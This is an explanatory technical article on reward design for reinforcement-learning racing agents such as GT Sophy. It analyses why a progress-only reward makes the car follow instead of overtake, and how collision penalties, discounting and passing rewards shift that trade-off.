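# Reward design for overly cautious reinforcement-learning agents: the case of the racing car that will not overtake

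## Rewards, policies and the car that will not overtake

Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) is a program that drives racing cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. Sony AI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In October 2021, four copies of GT Sophy beat four of the world's best Gran Turismo players by 104 points to 52. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that rewarding progress along the track did not by itself give the agent enough incentive to win. If an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, which collected large rewards without risking a catastrophic collision.

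The program worked correctly, but its designers wanted a racer and had rewarded the car for covering ground. A car that follows closely behind a fast rival covers a lot of ground. Wurman and colleagues got the agent to overtake by adding a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents. The racing car illustrates a few concepts that explain why the first reward failed and what such a correction does.

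### The car as a learning problem

Ten times a second, GT Sophy receives a description of its situation, called the state. The state includes the car's velocity and acceleration, the load on each tyre and how far each tyre is slipping. It also includes the shape of the track for roughly the next six seconds of travel, as 60 points along each edge and 60 along the centre line. Two lists, one for cars ahead and one for cars behind, give the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars. A flag signals contact with another car but does not indicate who was to blame.

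The agent responds with an action, a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the throttle or brake, and the other sets the steering. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In GT Sophy, it is a neural network with four hidden layers of 2,048 units each, and training adjusts that network. No programmer writes instructions for when to brake or where to pass.

The designers write the reward function, the formula that produces a number after every step. Its main term is the progress reward, the distance the car has covered along the centre line since the last observation. At a steady 200 km/h, this is about 5.6 metres per step. The formula also subtracts penalties for leaving the track, touching a wall and sliding the tyres. Training favours any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour the designers did not intend, so these details matter. Sony AI's *Training the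 World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) describes a version without the off-track penalty that lapped the Circuit de la Sarthe faster by ignoring the track limits. Under the game's rules, its line would have earned 28 seconds in penalties.

People still design the reward formula largely by hand. GT Sophy has since become a permanent feature of Gran Turismo 7, and the baseline version in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) has eight reward components, including progress, a penalty for any contact with another car and a reward for gaining position. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), its chief scientist, Peter Stone, considers choosing the reward part of the "art" of reinforcement learning and the algorithms that maximise it part of the science.

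An agent that maximised only its next reward would drive flat out into the first corner. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. GT Sophy's was 0.9896. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that if γ is written as 1 − 1/T, the agent looks ahead roughly T steps. For GT Sophy that is about 96 steps, or just under ten seconds. A reward one second away keeps 90% of its value, a reward ten seconds away 35%, and a reward half a minute away about 4%, so the finishing order of a race that lasts many minutes has very little effect on the discounted total.

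These figures explain the opening observation. A car that can hold 200 km/h indefinitely has a return of 5.6 divided by (1 − γ), or about 534 metres. A second car ten metres behind it at the same speed has the same return. The sum has no term for position, so the leader earns nothing for leading. Following lowers the agent's return only when the car in front is slower than the agent could go, which is why Wurman and colleagues add the condition that the opponent be fast enough.

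The agent cannot observe its future return, so it has to learn to estimate it. GT Sophy's training method uses two kinds of network: a policy, or actor, which picks actions, and a value function, or critic, which estimates the return that would follow each possible action in the current state. This estimate is called a Q-value. The critic learns from recorded driving, and training then shifts the policy towards actions with high Q-values. Because the policy is trained to maximise the average return, it can prefer following another car without being averse to risk. It will stay behind if pulling out to pass has a lower average return.

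Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) gives an example of these estimates from the October 2021 race, with GT Sophy side by side with an opponent on a straight. When GT Sophy is closer to the other car, the Q-value for driving straight on remains high, while the value for steering into the opponent drops sharply. An overly cautious agent would presumably have low Q-values for staying alongside at all.

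The designers wanted the agent to win, and they could have given it a single reward at the finish line, but a beginner that cannot complete a lap would never receive it. Designers therefore add terms that give earlier and more frequent feedback, a practice called reward shaping. Wurman and colleagues describe the progress reward and the driving penalties as shaping rewards. On an empty track, these worked very well. The agent could get round within a few hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the reference data. When the car is alone on the circuit, covering the most ground is nearly the same as setting the best lap time, but this is no longer true when another car is in the way.

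Shaping can go wrong. In Murphy's football example, a player rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly and ignore the match. One form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It assigns every state a number, Φ, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward at each step. But if the best policy under the original reward is to follow rather than overtake, it will still be to follow after shaping.

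### What makes a policy timid

Here, a timid policy is one that avoids opponents more than its designer wants and performs worse at the task as a result. The reward function may not match what the designer wants. Early versions of GT Sophy received a penalty for every collision they were involved in, and Sony AI found that they sometimes braked needlessly around other cars or gave way when one approached. To demonstrate the effect, the developers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. This is absurd as racing, but it may be close to the best policy under a reward function that penalizes contact far more than lost time.

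Caution is excessive only when it hurts performance on the task, because hanging back is sometimes good driving. Wurman and colleagues say one of GT Sophy's weaknesses is that it aggressively tries to pass an opponent who is about to serve a penalty, when a shrewd human would wait for that car to slow down. It also takes the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent enough road to pass it back. A policy that waited in these situations would be more cautious than GT Sophy and a better racer, so the number of overtakes alone does not measure timidity.

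The word "conservative" can be confusing because it has a technical meaning in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and gets no practice of its own during training. Conservatism has been the dominant design principle in that field, according to Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They mean pessimism about actions that the recordings do not cover. Conservative Q-Learning, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, deliberately lowers the Q-values of such actions so that the program does not choose them on the basis of high estimates with no data behind them. This kind of conservatism does not mean keeping clear of other cars. Given recordings of drivers who dive down the inside at every corner, a conservative method could well produce a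 driver who does the same, because the data support those actions. GT Sophy did not learn offline, since it practised in the game throughout its training. Wurman and colleagues call their penalty for all collisions "a conservative approach", but they are using the word in its everyday sense.

### Three causes

Sony AI's developers name three factors that together determine how an agent competes: the reward function, the agent's skill around other cars, and the opponents it trains against. Any of them can make a car hang back, because each affects the agent's estimate of whether passing is worthwhile. That estimate depends on the reward for completing a pass, the penalty for a crash and the probability of a crash. The reward function largely determines the reward and the penalty, while the agent's skill and its opponents determine the probability.

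The reward can favour caution even when the driver is excellent. A progress reward does this if it has no term for position, as in the example of the two cars at 200 km/h. A penalty for every contact, whoever caused it, does this more directly, because an agent can reduce it either by driving better or by keeping away from other cars. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where speeds are very high and collisions are hard to avoid, Wurman and colleagues found that merely raising this penalty produced "very timid agent behaviour".

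If an agent lacks the skill to hold its line beside another car, however, it really will crash often, so the critic's low value for passing is correct and braking is sensible. Song, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, met a related difficulty in an earlier project on the same game. When they trained a complete beginner with a reward for gaining ground on opponents, training settled too early on a weak policy. A car that can barely drive may need a great many attempts to complete a single pass, so it has almost nothing to learn passing from. Teaching the agent to drive fast alone before adding an opponent gave faster learning and a better final driver.

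Song and colleagues do not say that the weak policy was timid, so their result supports the skill explanation only in part. It does show that a reward for passing may achieve little if the agent cannot yet drive. Their order of lessons is not essential. Wurman and colleagues mixed solo driving, traffic and special passing exercises from the beginning and needed no sequence, which suggests that the agent mainly needs enough of the right practice.

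The opponents an agent trains against can also make it too cautious. Sony AI trained some agents against cars that were prone to cause accidents. These agents learned that being near another car tends to end in contact, and they kept away, a result the developers liken to "learned helplessness". The agent's estimate may be accurate for the cars it practised with but badly wrong for the cars it will race. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) also mentions agents that moved timidly aside when a human driver lunged at them from a safe distance, something no opponent had done in training. These agents had not learned that contact was likely; they had no experience of the situation, and their faulty response happened to be a cautious one.

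A change of reward can directly address only the first of these causes, by raising the reward for a completed pass or lowering the penalty for a collision. It does not directly improve the agent's driving skill or change how the training opponents drive. It may help indirectly, since an agent with more to gain from passing will attempt it more often and may improve with practice. But if the agent remains clumsy, a bigger reward for passing mostly leads to more crashes. If it has trained among reckless opponents, a bigger reward makes it more willing to pass but does not correct its mistaken view of other drivers.

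All three look the same from the trackside, where one car brakes behind another. They were hard to separate in GT Sophy's development. The early agents had a penalty for any collision and were sometimes timid. The final agent also had a small penalty for any collision but was not timid, which Sony AI attributes to better driving and better training opponents. That is plausible, but the rest of the reward function had also changed, so comparing the early and final agents does not show how much each change contributed. The reward is the easiest of the three to examine on paper because its terms are known exactly. With an assumed chance of crashing, one can calculate when staying behind earns more reward than trying to pass.

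## Theory: when staying behind earns more reward

Suppose a car has caught a slower rival and must either follow it or try to pass. The better choice depends on three returns. Call the return from following F, the return after a successful pass S, and the return after a crash K. If an attempt ends in a crash with probability q and otherwise succeeds, its expected return is (1 − q)S + qK. Setting this equal to F and solving for q gives the break-even crash probability:

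q* = (S − F) / (S − K)

Trying to pass earns more reward on average than staying behind if the chance of a crash is below q*, and less if it is above q*. The numerator of the fraction is the reward gained by completing a pass instead of staying behind, and the denominator is the difference in reward between a completed pass and a crash.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use the same equation to check reward functions for self-driving cars. They solve it for the chance of success, so their "indifference point" is 1 − q*, and compare it with the risk people would accept. Most of the published reward functions they tested allowed far too many crashes, which is the opposite of the timid racer's problem.

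### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, apart from the discount factor of 0.9896 and the ten decisions a second, which are GT Sophy's. The rival drives at 50 m/s (180 km/h), and the agent could do 52 m/s on a clear track. The only positive reward is for progress, so following earns 5 per step and running free earns 5.2. Dividing by 1 − γ gives a return of about 481 for following and 500 after a pass. A crash ends all further reward and costs a penalty C, so K is −C and

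q* = 19.2 / (500 + C)

With no penalty, the threshold is 3.8%, or one crash in 26 attempts. A penalty of 500, the reward for ten seconds of driving at 50 m/s, lowers it to 1.9%, and a penalty of 5,000 lowers it to 0.35%. An agent that crashes in 1% of its attempts should therefore pass in the first two cases and stay behind in the third.

The example assumes that the pass takes no time, that every attempt ends in either success or a crash, and that following is perfectly safe. If following also carries some risk of contact, a large enough penalty makes following unattractive too, which would explain why the demonstration agent pulled off the road.

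The car also has only one chance to pass, whereas a real driver can wait for a better place. Waiting five seconds reduces the return by about 8 metres. If the car can then pass without risk on the next straight, passing now is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below 1.6%, even with no collision penalty. Under the reward as written, hanging back is therefore sometimes good judgement.

Whether a crash ends all further reward depends on the system. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), a study of one-tenth-scale cars, a collision subtracts 25 from the reward and ends the run. In the code that Wurman and colleagues published for GT Sophy, a crash does not end the run, so the car loses time but then continues to collect reward.

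### What moves the threshold

The table gives the break-even crash probability when one or two assumptions change. In the rows with a five-second stop, the crashed car earns no reward during the stop and then follows another car at 50 m/s.

| Assumption | No penalty | C = 500 | C = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.8% | 1.9% | 0.35% |
| Free speed 55 m/s, not 52 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 0.87% |
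| Crash costs a five-second stop | 8.9% | 2.7% | 0.37% |
| γ = 0.98 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0.19% |
| γ = 0.999 | 3.8% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| γ = 0.999 and a five-second stop | 45% | 21% | 3.7% |

A bigger speed advantage makes a pass worth more. With no penalty, the threshold in the original example is 1 − 50/52, the share of its free speed that the agent loses by following. If the rival is as fast as the agent, S equals F and the threshold is zero, so any chance of a crash makes an attempt not worthwhile, however small the penalty.

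The progress lost in a crash matters most when the crash penalty is small. Letting the car rejoin after five seconds more than doubles the threshold when there is no penalty, but barely changes it when the penalty is 5,000.

The discount factor also reduces the value of a lasting speed advantage. GT Sophy's time scale of 96 steps, or 9.6 seconds, is only a rule of thumb for the agent's horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon more exactly, as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction of the total discount weight. With that fraction set at 5%, GT Sophy's horizon is 287 steps, or about 29 seconds. A 2 m/s advantage held for twenty minutes gains 2,400 metres of track but adds only 19 metres to the discounted return.

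A collision penalty, by contrast, applies in full at the moment of contact. Over a longer horizon, the gain from overtaking has more time to build up and offset the penalty, so the thresholds in the last two columns rise with γ. If there is no penalty and a crash ends the episode, the discount factor cancels out because it scales the gain and the loss equally.

A short horizon can also make a car less cautious. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an earlier agent to drive alone with discount factors of about 0.98, a time scale of roughly five seconds. They found that discounting reduced the incentive to brake, because much of the loss from hitting a wall comes later. Without a wall penalty, their cars scraped along the walls in sharp corners.

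A higher γ does not always favour the choice with the later payoff either. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one branch pays 10 at once and the other pays 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch is better only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain. A pass that the rival soon reverses also brings a gain followed by a loss.

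Designers could avoid most of this by not discounting. The agent in *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (2025) has a discount factor of 1, so maximising its return is the same as minimising total race time. But it makes only one decision per lap. A driver making ten decisions a second makes 12,000 in twenty minutes, and it is hard to work out which of them led to the result. Fuchs and colleagues describe the choice of discount factor as a trade-off between a reward that is easy to attribute to particular actions but biased, and one that is closer to the real goal.

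### Caution without risk aversion

The agent in the example maximises its average return, so it is risk-neutral and ignores how widely the outcomes vary. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a choice between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. Many people would want an agent to take the 5, but a risk-neutral agent takes the gamble because its average reward is 5.5. The racing agent stays behind because a successful pass gains it 19 and a crash loses it at least 481.

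Some training methods do take the spread of outcomes into account. Three common objectives, with G for the return, are:

- Mean-variance, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average: E[G] − κVar[G].
- Entropic risk, (1/β) log E[exp(βG)]. As *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) explains, a negative β makes the agent risk-averse, and as β approaches zero the objective becomes the ordinary average.
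- Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

Using CVaR changes the agent's decision in the worked example. With a 1% chance of a crash and no collision penalty, attempting the pass returns 495 on average, compared with 481 for staying behind, so a risk-neutral agent attempts it. But one in five of the worst 5% of attempts is a crash, which lowers the average return for that group to 400. An agent that maximises this worst-case average therefore stays behind. Its break-even crash probability is 0.19%, one-twentieth of the risk-neutral agent's.

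*RACER* (2024), a study of fast off-road driving, shows the same gap in a trained system. Its critic is an ensemble of networks that predict the distribution of returns. In one case that ended in failure, only some of the networks predicted it, and the mean stayed fairly high while CVaR fell sharply. Designers usually adopt objectives like CVaR to make a car safer. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses CVaR for road driving because a policy with a high expected return may still have a real chance of an unsafe outcome.

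GT Sophy could in principle have used an objective like this, because its critic learns 32 points on the distribution of returns. Its policy instead trains on their mean. Training uses the lower of two critics' estimates to counter overestimation, so in practice the agent is not perfectly risk-neutral and may be slightly pessimistic where the critics disagree.

A heavier collision penalty can make an agent behave as if it were risk-averse, but the agent is still risk-neutral, with different rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any discount factor of at least 0.5, no ordinary reward function can reproduce the standard risk-averse objectives across all possible sequences of events. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, whereas an ordinary reward function always has a best policy that depends only on the current state.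 Their result concerns the ranking of all policies, but a designer can still find a reward that makes one particular cautious policy best, so watching a car hang back does not reveal which kind of objective it has. For a risk-neutral agent like the one in the example, the things to change are the sizes of the rewards and the chance of crashing.

### Giving up before passing pays

So far the chance of a crash has been fixed, but in training it should fall with practice. Suppose a beginner crashes in 30% of its attempts to pass, but would crash in only 1% after enough of them. With a penalty of 500, passing earns more reward than following only if the chance of a crash is below 1.9%, so the beginner should follow until it becomes more skilled. Training therefore moves it towards following, its attempts to pass become rare, and it may never acquire the skill that would make passing earn more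 reward. This can happen even if the critic makes no mistakes. Knox and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a learner correctly concludes that it is not yet safe enough to drive and gets stuck not moving.

Mistaken estimates can make the problem worse, through what psychologists call the hot stove effect. A learner that avoids options with poor results rarely discovers that it has judged one too harshly, but it keeps trying an overrated option and so corrects its estimate. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even if the learner samples the disliked option less often instead of avoiding it entirely. In one example, an option has a true average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the results so far are positive but only once more if they are negative. Its final estimate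 averages −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time. The resulting avoidance can look like risk aversion.

Better reasoning does not entirely remove the problem. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) proves that even an optimal experimenter, choosing between a risky option and a safe one, stops experimenting only after a bad outcome. In Denrell's model, the bias disappears if the learner keeps sampling for long enough. GT Sophy's training includes a small bonus for varied actions, which helps it keep experimenting. But a pass takes a coordinated sequence of steering and braking, which random variation will seldom produce.

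Several projects outside overtaking have found that learners freeze under penalties. Fuchs and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty for touching a wall. Depending on the size of the penalty, the car either ignored it or braked fully and stood still, so they made the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed. In *OptLayer* (2017), a simulated robot never learned to avoid obstacles when the penalty for a collision was 20, while a penalty of 1,000 reduced collisions but discouraged exploration.

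Standing still may have been the best policy under some of these rewards. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides better evidence of a learning trap. Its four-legged robot could learn to stand still because that kept several penalties low. The developers started the penalties at zero and gradually raised them to full strength, so that the robot first learned to move as commanded. The final reward was the same, which suggests that the order of learning had been at least part of the problem.

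### What a lower collision penalty leaves unsolved

Lowering the collision penalty raises the break-even crash probability and gives a beginner more room to practise. In the original example, though, removing the penalty altogether raises that probability only to 3.8%, which is still far too low for a beginner that crashes in 30% of its attempts. Against an equally fast rival, the break-even probability remains zero because passing still earns no extra reward.

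The penalty also covers every other kind of contact, so lowering it to encourage overtaking reduces the punishment for pushing a rival wide or running into the car ahead. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) found a narrow useful range of collision penalties for simulated pedestrians. They reached their goals most reliably with a penalty of about 0.05 and did worse when it was much higher or lower.

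Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its intended value as the driver improves. Song and colleagues did something similar in Gran Turismo, increasing the collision penalty only after their car had learned to race and overtake. However, *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that a changing penalty gives the critic a moving target, which can lead the policy to settle on a poor solution. A gradual increase can give the agent time to become skilled, but the final threshold still applies once the penalty reaches its final value. If a pass gains almost nothing, even a skilled driver will then earn more by staying behind. Changing that requires a larger S − F, which a reward for gaining ground provides.

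## Theory: what a reward for passing changes

Song and colleagues introduced a reward for gaining ground in their Gran Turismo overtaking project, and Wurman and colleagues adapted it for GT Sophy. Both versions measure the gap to each opponent along the centre line of the track and reward the agent when the gap changes in its favour. The agent therefore collects the reward throughout a pass, with no extra reward at the moment the cars change places.

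### The two formulas

At each step t, Song and colleagues add this term to the reward:

c_r · Σᵢ ρᵢ [Δᵢ(t − 1) − Δᵢ(t)]

Δᵢ(t) is the position of opponent i along the centre line minus the agent's own position, so it is positive when the opponent is ahead and negative when it is behind. The bracket is the number of metres the agent has gained on that opponent since the last step. If the opponent was 12 metres ahead and is now 11.8, the bracket is 0.2. If the opponent was 8 metres behind and is now 7.8, the agent has lost ground and the bracket is −0.2. The factor ρᵢ is 1 if the opponent is within a distance c_d of the agent, ahead or behind, and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every other car, and c_r sets how much each metre gained counts relative to the other rewards and penalties.

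Song and colleagues wanted a continuous signal that would draw the agent towards a car in front and then, once it was past, encourage it to extend the gap. GT Sophy's passing bonus works the same way:

R = Σᵢ (dᵢ − dᵢ′) · max(1(dᵢ), 1(dᵢ′))

Here dᵢ and dᵢ′ are the signed distances from the agent to opponent i before and after the step. The function 1(d) equals 1 if the opponent is at most 20 metres behind the agent or at most 40 metres ahead, and 0 otherwise. Because of the max, a step counts if the opponent was in range either before or after it.

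That last detail closes a small loophole. Song and colleagues check only the current distance, as does *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same limits of 20 and 40 metres for an agent that drives from camera images. Under both formulas, a car that drops out of range behind a rival isn't penalised for the step that takes it out of range but is rewarded for the step that brings it back, though this hardly matters at 0.2 metres a step.

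Wurman and colleagues also switched the bonus off in the first and last chicanes of the Circuit de la Sarthe, where the agent could have gained ground on its rivals by cutting the corner.

### The example with a passing reward

The worked example adds a passing reward with a weight of 0.5 to a case where the rival drives at 50 m/s and the agent could drive at 52 m/s. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gran Turismo 7 reward function that uses this weight by default.

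An agent that follows at a constant 10 metres earns nothing from the new term. An agent that pulls out and gains 0.2 metres a step needs 150 steps, or 15 seconds, to get from 10 metres behind to 20 metres ahead, where the rival goes out of range. It earns 0.1 at each step, which adds up to 15. Discounting reduces this to 7.6, so

q* = (19.2 + 7.6) / (500 + 7.6 + C)

The threshold rises from 3.8% to 5.3% with no collision penalty, and from 1.9% to 2.7% with a penalty of 500. The table also includes two larger weights. Lee and colleagues use a weight of 3, and at a weight of 5.9 the agent would accept a 10% risk of crashing despite a penalty of 500.

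| Weight of passing reward | No penalty | C = 500 | C = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 0.49% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| 5.9 | 18.5% | 10.0% | 2.0% |

At its default weight, the reward for passing has a modest effect. It would change the decision of a driver who crashes in 2% or 2.5% of attempts when the penalty is 500, but not the decision of a beginner who crashes in 30%. Passing would become worthwhile for the beginner only at a weight of about 26. At that weight, a skilled driver would become reckless and keep attempting passes in places where nearly a third of them end in a crash.

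The passing term makes the most difference against an equally fast rival. With only a progress reward, the threshold there was zero whatever the penalty. If the agent can gain the same 30 metres at the same rate, perhaps because the rival makes a mistake, the passing term alone raises the threshold to about 1.6% with no penalty and 0.8% with a penalty of 500.

Two features of the formula affect these figures. First, 40 of the 60 metres over which a rival counts lie behind the rival, so an agent can collect most of the reward by catching up and then staying behind. Only the remaining distance gives it a reason to pass, and from 1 metre behind, that distance is worth 6.4 instead of 7.6. Second, the formula sums over opponents, which strengthens the incentive to pass. With four rivals in range, a metre gained on all of them counts four times, so the same agent has more reason to take risks in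 traffic than in a duel.

### Why potential-based shaping would not work

The passing reward closely resembles potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such an addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The proof is short. Over T steps, the addition changes the return by

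[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and each later pair of neighbouring brackets cancels in the same way. Only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs* that the first of these terms goes to zero if the task never ends and Φ is bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gets the same bonus and the ranking of policies does not change.

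Suppose the designers of the racing car had used this form, with Φ equal to half the agent's lead in metres. A car 10 metres behind has a Φ of −5, so every option gains 5. The value of following rises from 481 to 486, that of a successful pass from 500 to 505, and that of a crash from −C to 5 − C. The differences between the options do not change, so the break-even crash probability stays at 3.8% or 1.9%.

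The agent still earns a reward for each metre it gains. But a car that stays 10 metres behind now also earns 0.052 at every step, because γ × (−5) − (−5) = 0.052. A car that stays 20 metres ahead loses 0.104 at every step. Over time, these amounts exactly cancel the advantage of having passed.

When a crash ends the run, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on when and where the car crashed. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a remedy by Marek Grześ, which adjusts the potential at the end of the episode. The figures above assume that the final potential is zero.

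Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the best policies whatever the rules for moving from one state to the next. Jenner and colleagues show that this remains true even if the guarantee has to hold for only a much smaller set of rules. A designer who wants to change the best policy therefore needs a different kind of added reward. Such a reward might still leave the best policy of a particular game unchanged, so the designer has to check the size of the reward, as in the table above.

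Potential-based shaping can still help an agent learn. Klassen's 2016 lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that the ideal Φ for a state is the best return available from it, since this would make learning easy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, proves that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as one without it that starts with Q-values based on Φ. The shaping therefore amounts to changing the initial estimates, which experience then corrects.

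Higher initial estimates for being ahead might keep a car that is still learning from giving up on passing too early. But if following is the best policy even for a skilled driver, better estimates only help the car learn to follow sooner. The benefit for learning may also be small. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, although they were much less sensitive to the choice of scale than ordinary shaping terms.

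### A running payment for being ahead

The passing reward differs from potential-based shaping by a single factor of γ. Let Φ be the agent's lead over one opponent in metres, negative when the agent is behind, and ignore the distance limit for now. The passing reward at each step, before weighting, is Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t), which can be split into two parts:

Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) = [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s_{t+1})

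The bracket is potential-based shaping and adds up to −Φ(s₀). Over the whole future, then,

Σ γᵗ[Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Φ(s_{t+1})

The agent cannot affect the first term on the right. The second term gives it a reward at each step in proportion to its lead, which becomes a penalty when it is behind. With GT Sophy's discount factor, 1 − γ is 0.0104. At a weight of 0.5, a car that stays 20 metres ahead in effect receives 0.104 per step, as much as it would get by driving about 1 m/s faster. A car that stays 10 metres behind in effect receives a penalty of 0.052 per step. A reward for changes in position therefore gives the agent a lasting reason to be in front, which the progress reward did not.

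This extra reward exists only because the agent discounts. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same difference, Φ(next state) − Φ(state), as potential-based shaping for agents that do not discount, and notes that it leaves the total reward around any loop unchanged. The passing reward also matters less relative to progress as γ approaches 1. In the example, it adds 40% to the gain from passing when γ is 0.9896 but only 7% when γ is 0.999, because the agent then gives much more weight to the distance it will cover at the higher speed. The passing reward therefore partly makes up for the low weight that an agent with a short horizon gives to later progress.

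A designer could also reward the lead itself. *Dreaming to Assist* (2024), a study of shared control between a human and an AI in racing, uses a passing reward of ten times the lead in metres at every step, whenever the cars are within 800 metres of each other. The derivation shows that rewarding the lead and rewarding changes in the lead favour the same policies if the weights differ by a factor of 1 − γ and the race has no end. They can favour different policies when a crash ends the run. If the lead itself is rewarded, a car that is behind loses reward at every step, so crashing would stop the losses. A car rewarded only for changes in the lead has no such incentive to crash, because it loses nothing by staying the same distance behind.

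### What the distance limit does

Without a distance limit, the change in the agent's lead is its own progress minus the opponent's. If the agent cannot affect how fast the opponent drives, the passing reward is little more than a second progress reward. It would still make the agent bolder, by making the loss from a crash smaller relative to the reward for speed. In the example, the threshold with no penalty would be 5.7%, compared with 5.3% under GT Sophy's limits. But the agent would be rewarded for pulling away from a rival far behind just as it would for passing one. In a race against 19 opponents, a weight of 0.5 would add 9.5 to the reward for each metre of progress, which could outweigh the penalties for leaving the track or hitting a wall.

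With the limit, the passing reward tracks the agent's lead only between 40 metres behind the rival and 20 metres ahead, apart from small differences on the steps that cross those boundaries. The derivation still holds for this capped lead. The cumulative passing reward reaches its maximum at 20 metres ahead, and beyond that only the progress reward encourages the agent to keep moving forward. A rival 100 metres ahead has no immediate effect on the passing reward, whatever its speed. The limit therefore concentrates the extra incentive on the part of the race where a timid agent would hang back.

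### Why losing ground has to cost something

Rewarding the agent for passing without penalizing it for being passed would give it a reason to pass the same car repeatedly. Suppose it receives 10 for each pass and loses 5 in progress whenever it slows down to let the rival back through. Each time it drops back and passes again, it gains 5, and it can do this for the whole race. With a penalty of 10 for being passed, it loses 5 each time instead. Discounting makes this behavior even less attractive, because the losses from dropping back come before the reward for the new pass.

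Shaping has produced a loop like this in practice. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, which Klassen quotes, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

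Wurman and colleagues give the same reason for the negative half of GT Sophy's passing bonus, which they say ensured that there were no profitable loops to exploit. A one-sided bonus would have been vulnerable even if the agent never deliberately dropped back, because the gap between two cars, measured in metres, shrinks when they brake and grows when they accelerate. A car that follows half a second behind its rival is 35 metres back at 70 m/s and 10 metres back at 20 m/s. If only gains counted, the car would be credited with 25 metres each time it braked from 70 to 20 m/s, worth 12.5 at a weight of 0.5, and the bonus would reward the following it was meant to discourage. When losses count equally, the car is penalised for the same 25 metres as it accelerates out of the corner.

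The same check is useful for other passing rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a language model wrote many candidate reward functions. Common terms rewarded the agent for improving its race position, closing the gap to the next car ahead and overtaking without a collision. Whether such terms create loops depends on whether the agent loses as much when it drops a place or falls back as it gains when it moves up or closes in.

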